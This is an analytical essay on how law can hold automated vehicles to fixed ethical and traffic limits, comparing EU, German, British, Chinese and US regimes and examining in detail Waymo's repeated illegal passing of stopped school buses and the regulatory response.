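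Inspectors can prove more about some limits by reading the formula that compares paths and confirming that none of its inputs carries information about age. The proof holds until somebody changes the formula or its inputs, and an authority can check for that at each update. End-to-end networks have no such formula to read. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a paper Japan wrote for the UN group, Japan listed three problems with these networks. Their decisions are hard to see into, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan suggested that the group discuss special requirements for them.

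Testing cannot confirm that a car meets the UN's clause that driving "shall not cause collisions." The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objects that an absolute rule makes no allowance for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. It recommends requiring the absence of unreasonable risk instead. That standard is sensible for collisions, for the same reasons that "never cause a death" fails as a moral rule. Extending it to the ban on giving some people more weight than others would be a mistake, because a developer could then defend a small preference for the young as reasonable.

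### Five legal systems

In the EU, the ban on weighting is a condition of the car's approval, so an authority can refuse a design that breaks it, before anyone has been hurt. The authority still needs evidence of how the planner weighs people, but the safety case might describe this only in general terms.

Germany's Road Traffic Act also contains the ban, so a committee revising technical rules cannot remove it from German law. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the vehicle an operating permit, and a separate authority approves the area where it will drive. A human technical supervisor must be able to switch the car off remotely. These requirements give officials several chances to stop an unsafe service, but none would necessarily reveal a preference inside a neural network. If EU and German approval rules conflicted, EU law would prevail.

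In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company answerable for how an authorised car drives and requires it to keep the car up to standard while the authorisation lasts. The government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and withholding certain safety information is a crime. Gardner (2026), a British lawyer, expects the UN rules to inform the technical approval, with the Act adding authorisation, licensing and in-use rules. Much of the secondary legislation is still to come.

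Britain's draft safety principle against a disproportionate increase in risk for any group concerns results, so a British regulator could act on evidence that a fleet endangers older cyclists without proving why. The EU ban concerns the reasons behind a car's decisions. It would be the better tool if a planner favoured the young only in rare emergencies, because the bias might never appear in the results.

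China has helped write the UN rules and is preparing its own safety standard. Its delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national text builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to a session report filed with UNECE's *ADS* (2026). More detail should make it easier to tell whether a car complies, but it may also make it easier for developers to train for the tests. China's industry ministry already requires carmakers to get its approval for remote updates that add or change automated driving functions.

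In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, the federal standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. The states decide whether driverless cars may operate. No federal official approves an update before release, and NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through recalls. In a 2026 recall, Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather and updated their maps by 20 April, before it had developed a final remedy.

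A recall requires a safety defect or a breach of a federal standard. NHTSA might struggle to show either in a planner that crashed less often than human drivers but gave older people's lives less weight. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and accessible design, among others, but none on choosing between people. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over self-driving cars and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

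American law could accommodate a fixed limit. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that nobody can yet measure the performance of a "competent and careful" driver. A paired test can meet the requirement for objectivity. For example, a rule could require that the car's path differ by no more than 10 centimetres when only a pedestrian's apparent age is changed. Two laboratories could test this and agree on the result, though the rule would still need an exception for slowing down near children.

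### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates high-risk AI, but little of it applies directly to cars. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by certain older laws, including vehicle approval law, from nearly all of the Act's duties. The Act instead amends those older laws so that when the European Commission adopts new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

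Those requirements include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and examining training data for biases that could affect people's safety or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Commission could use the last of these to require manufacturers to report how often their detectors miss children or wheelchair users. But "take into account" leaves the Commission a lot of discretion, and manufacturers have no new duty until it changes the vehicle rules, so the AI Act does not yet forbid a car to discriminate.

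### Who could notice a breach

Outsiders can often discover a safety defect even if the company says nothing. If an update makes cars brake late, people get hurt, the police write reports, and the recorders store the speed and braking. Passengers and bystanders may also film the near misses.

A car can breach an ethical limit without leaving evidence of the breach. A recorder can show that a car steered left, but not whether it would have steered right if the person on the left had been younger. A cyclist who gets 1.6 metres of clearance can't know that others get 1.85.

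Crash statistics would help, but slowly. Suppose older people are 20% of the cyclists a fleet overtakes, and an update makes each of them 30% more likely to be hit than a younger cyclist. Among 100 collisions, about 25 would involve older cyclists instead of 20, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in eight. Among 1,000 collisions, about 245 would involve older cyclists instead of 200, which is hard to explain by chance. By then a thousand cyclists would have been hit, and the company would probably have replaced the software many times. The police would also have to record the cyclists' ages.

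The developer is best placed to notice, because it has the training data, the scoring formulas and the means to run paired tests, but it also has the least reason to publish a bad result. An approval authority can demand the same material if it knows what to ask for. The International Transport Forum recommends letting public authorities or approved third parties verify that companies meet ethical requirements when they acquire and process data, but notes that the necessary skills are concentrated in the private sector. An independent laboratory could run the paired tests without seeing any trade secrets if the company were required to supply a working copy of each version.

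Inspectors also need a test for each rule they enforce. In September 2026, Britain told the UN group that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no assessment provision of their own, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the ban on weighting people were added without such a provision, a manufacturer could declare that it complied and officials would have no set way to check.

The company's engineers may be the first to learn that a limit no longer holds, for instance when one of them runs a comparison nobody asked for. The UN rules require manufacturers to report collisions, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications, among other events. An authorised update that treats older cyclists worse fits none of these categories, so regulators would have to add failed tests of protected limits to the list.

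## How Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses

The American rule about school buses is one of the easiest traffic rules to state. When a school bus stops and flashes its red lights or swings out its stop arm, a sign on the driver's side, other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. The rule protects children, who may cross in front of the bus where drivers can't see them. Drivers can follow it without weighing one person's safety against another's, and the wait is usually about a minute. If developers can keep any limit fixed in a car that learns, they should be able to keep this one. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began breaking the rule repeatedly, and they continued to break it after the company announced a fix.

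### From Atlanta to a second federal inquiry

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away along the other side. It passed close to children who were getting off and passed the extended stop arm. The federal regulator NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

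The news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own footage. Its drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but all 519 of its buses carry cameras. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo said its fix was sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal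 school bus passing* (2025).

Five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that it had updated its software. These five are weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought, because some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo sent out the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, and NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest of the five passes to 14 November.

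That explanation does not fit the incident on 1 December. A Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. Every car had received the software by 17 November, so the recall put an existing fix on record and required no new repair. NHTSA had pressed Waymo to file. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, its head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka (2025), asked the company on 24 November whether it planned to do so.

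Early that month the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different makers for four hours of tests. The district's transport director says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier fix worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

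The total is not public, but the Austin figures give a rough minimum. If NHTSA counted all 19 passes that Austin had recorded by then, at least 20 others must have happened after the fix. Austin's count had risen by only five by mid-January, so the rest happened later or in other cities.

Opening a query is not a finding against the company. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is some evidence that later updates worked. That evidence is limited because not every city has cameras on its buses, and schools were closed for part of the period.

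### A change in prediction that weakened a rule

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, the company released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. This version sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and so moved the car on.

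Engineers had changed a prediction, and the new prediction caused a different goal to override the rule about school buses, which had not changed. A cap on estimated risk can fail in the same way when an update lowers the estimate.

Waymo says its updated software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying still for a bus with active signals. If staying still had already ranked strictly higher, the faulty prediction would have done no harm, provided the software recognised the signals. The safety engineer Phil Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the bus won't move until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so a waiting car has no reason to make room for it.

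The first such event in Waymo's chronology happened on 22 September, and the rollout ended eight weeks later. The company kept its cars driving near school buses throughout that period.

This explanation covers only the incidents in which the car was stopped or stopping and then moved off. Koopman points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly slows, and Austin's transport director also said that some cars did not stop at all.

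The dates and numbers don't fully match either. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. According to FOX 7 Austin, the district's count started in the first week of classes in August. The new software didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September, so any violation in August probably had another cause.

An obvious possible cause is that the cars failed to recognise the buses' signals. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Waymo told a local television station it was testing with school buses to better understand their lighting patterns. Engineers would have little reason to study the lights if they thought the cars passed the buses only to get out of the way.

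Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved towards end-to-end learning, which he expects to work well in ordinary traffic but to be hard to correct in unusual cases. The recall report doesn't support his speculation about Waymo, since engineers could also rank two goals wrongly in a conventional planner.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to identify the causes of every incident and explain the car's decisions in each. Eleven months later, the agency still planned to use its new query to determine what caused the incidents that occurred after the fix.

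### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented violation happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order changes, gives a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was picking up students in the right-hand westbound lane of an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.
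2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, before any other vehicle did.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car's software sent a question to remote assistance, the human staff who help driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
6. An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
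7. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, though School Bus Fleet attributed the incident to human error in its headline. The employee's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not said what the employee could see on the screen or how long they had to reply.

The software's uncertainty also contributed, since it needed help reading signals designed to be easy to notice. It may have treated the passing cars as evidence that the bus was not loading, though nothing published confirms this.

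The design of the exchange matters as much as the wrong answer, because it let one person override the car's correct decision to stop. Suppose the fleet sends 200 such questions a week about buses whose signals are on, and staff wrongly answer "No" to 1 in 100. Two cars a week would then pass a loading bus. If two employees had to answer "No" separately before the car could proceed, and their mistakes were independent, the figure would fall to about one a year. But the same poor video might mislead both.

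A stricter design would let remote staff tell a car to stay stopped, but never let them tell it to pass a school bus that might be loading. Cars would then sometimes wait behind a bus that had broken down, and Waymo would have to send somebody to move them. That seems acceptable for a rule that is supposed to be absolute. A runtime check could enforce the rule by rejecting any path past a stopped school bus, whatever the planner or the remote staff proposed. The check would still need to recognise the bus, but not whether its lights were flashing.

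### A child in Santa Monica and closed freeways

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened its school bus investigation, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road in front of it, past a large SUV. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the Waymo car's speed at 17 mph (27 km/h) before it braked. The girl reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

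The investigation continues, but the published facts don't show a breach of any fixed rule. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit the child, although a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Here the likely problem is late detection, because the queue hid her. A car with a half-second reaction time that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 7.4 metres to stop from 17 mph, but 3.5 metres from 10 mph. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might well have gone slower, but it is much harder to write a test for slowing down when children are probably around than for stopping for a school bus.

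The freeway incidents resemble the school bus case more closely, because the cars may again have put another goal ahead of a plain prohibition. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes that workers had closed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, attributes the May incidents to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

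Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways on 25 June. In November its cars drove into another freeway closure, and California barred them from the state's freeways. By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars in two separate recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

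After the freeway events in April and again in May, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changes in place, but in Austin it kept operating during school hours after 19 violations. Leaving the freeways is easier for the company because its cars can take other roads, whereas the Austin school district wanted them off every road for more than eight hours a day.

The following table sets out what failed in each case, as far as anyone has published it:

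| Incident | What the car did | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, September 2025 | Stopped, then drove round the bus | Probably the planner's priorities, after a wrong prediction |
| Austin, autumn 2025 | Stopped or slowed, then moved off | The same, according to Waymo |
| Austin, autumn 2025 | Never visibly slowed | Unpublished; perception is a likely cause |
| Austin, 1 December 2025 | Passed after nearly a minute of flashing lights | Unpublished |
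| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stopped, then passed after a wrong answer | Remote staff, after uncertain perception; official cause pending |
| Austin, 14 January 2026 | Passed a bus on a special-needs route | Unpublished |
| Other school bus incidents after the fix | Passed stopped buses | Unpublished |
| Santa Monica, January 2026 | Hit a child who ran out | Probably late detection; official cause pending |
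| Phoenix, April 2026 | Drove past ramp closure signs | Perception |
| Bay Area, May 2026 | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Priorities, perception or both |
| California freeway, November 2026 | Entered a construction closure | Not yet clear |

The law was clear in every school bus case, and the failures came from the software and people that had to apply it. The public record explains fewer than half of those failures.

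### Waymo's crash record

Waymo usually answers criticism by citing its safety record. In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, the company claims a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* includes the company's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo's later analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes.

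Waymo made these calculations itself, but the differences are large and based on a very large number of miles, so its cars are very probably much safer than human drivers overall.

The record is less informative about school buses. Encounters with stopped buses are a tiny part of all driving, so a fleet could handle them badly without visibly affecting its average. The August 2025 release also introduced at least one of the faults, and most of the miles came from other versions of the software. Koopman makes this point about the company's mileage claims generally.

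Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo also says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week and have never hit anyone while passing one. The number of encounters is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those buses had their signals on, since passing a school bus is legal when its signals are off. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often its cars have met stopped school buses.

The absence of collisions proves little. Even if the 24 collision-free passes in Austin were a random sample, they would be compatible with a collision risk as high as 12% per pass. The true risk is surely far lower, because the sensors and collision avoidance kept working while the cars drove past, as Waymo noted in its recall report. But they were also working in Santa Monica, where a child ran out from between vehicles. Drivers have to stop for school buses because children also run out near them.

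Human drivers commit the great majority of violations in Austin, more than 7,000, but their rate appears to be lower than Waymo's. Koopman estimates that about 1% of the area's human drivers have been caught, whereas Waymo's 24 violations equal 12% of its local fleet of about 200 cars.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and roughly 2,000 cars imply 1,000 miles per car each week, perhaps four times what a typical private car covers. Adjusting for this cuts Waymo's 12% to about 3%, still worse than the human rate. About 98% of the people who received a ticket in one semester did not get a second. A single software update should be able to correct a whole fleet more reliably than tickets correct drivers, but Waymo's update did not do so.

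### Whether fewer injuries can excuse the breaches

In Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, a reader argues that it may be worth accepting self-driving cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they are much safer overall and the result is far fewer deaths and injuries.

By a rough calculation, this objection is stronger than Koopman allows. Suppose the Austin fleet drives 80,000 miles a week during the hours the district named, and that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles while Waymo's cars have 0.8, in line with the fivefold reduction. If human drivers took over all of those trips, they would cause about 0.26 more injury crashes a week, or roughly one a month. The district reported 1.5 illegal passes a week, so suspending the service would prevent about six a month. The suspension would do more harm than good unless at least one in six of those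 passes would injure somebody.

That calculation is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road for eight hours a day, but it does not excuse the breaches, because Waymo had other choices. Koopman suggests avoiding bus stops when buses are scheduled to use them, treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, or putting safety drivers in the cars. Austin's district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Any of Koopman's measures would have kept most of the benefit of Waymo's safer driving.

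Waymo's cars could also have had the same low crash rate, or a slightly lower one, while stopping for every school bus. Absolutists and consequentialists use examples in which people must choose between following a rule and reducing injuries, but Waymo didn't face that choice. Its overall safety is a reason to let its cars operate, but not a reason to let them pass stopped school buses.

Koopman makes a similar point about human drivers, who can't avoid a ticket by showing that they have never hit a child. Somebody who passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence, and he proposes a comparable points system for automated vehicles. Banning a whole fleet from driving would be too blunt, for the reason the calculation gives. It would be better to suspend a company's permission only for the situation it handles badly.

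California did roughly this when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets. An equivalent order for Austin would have kept the cars away from school bus stops at the district's scheduled times until independent tests showed that the cars stopped for buses and stayed stopped.
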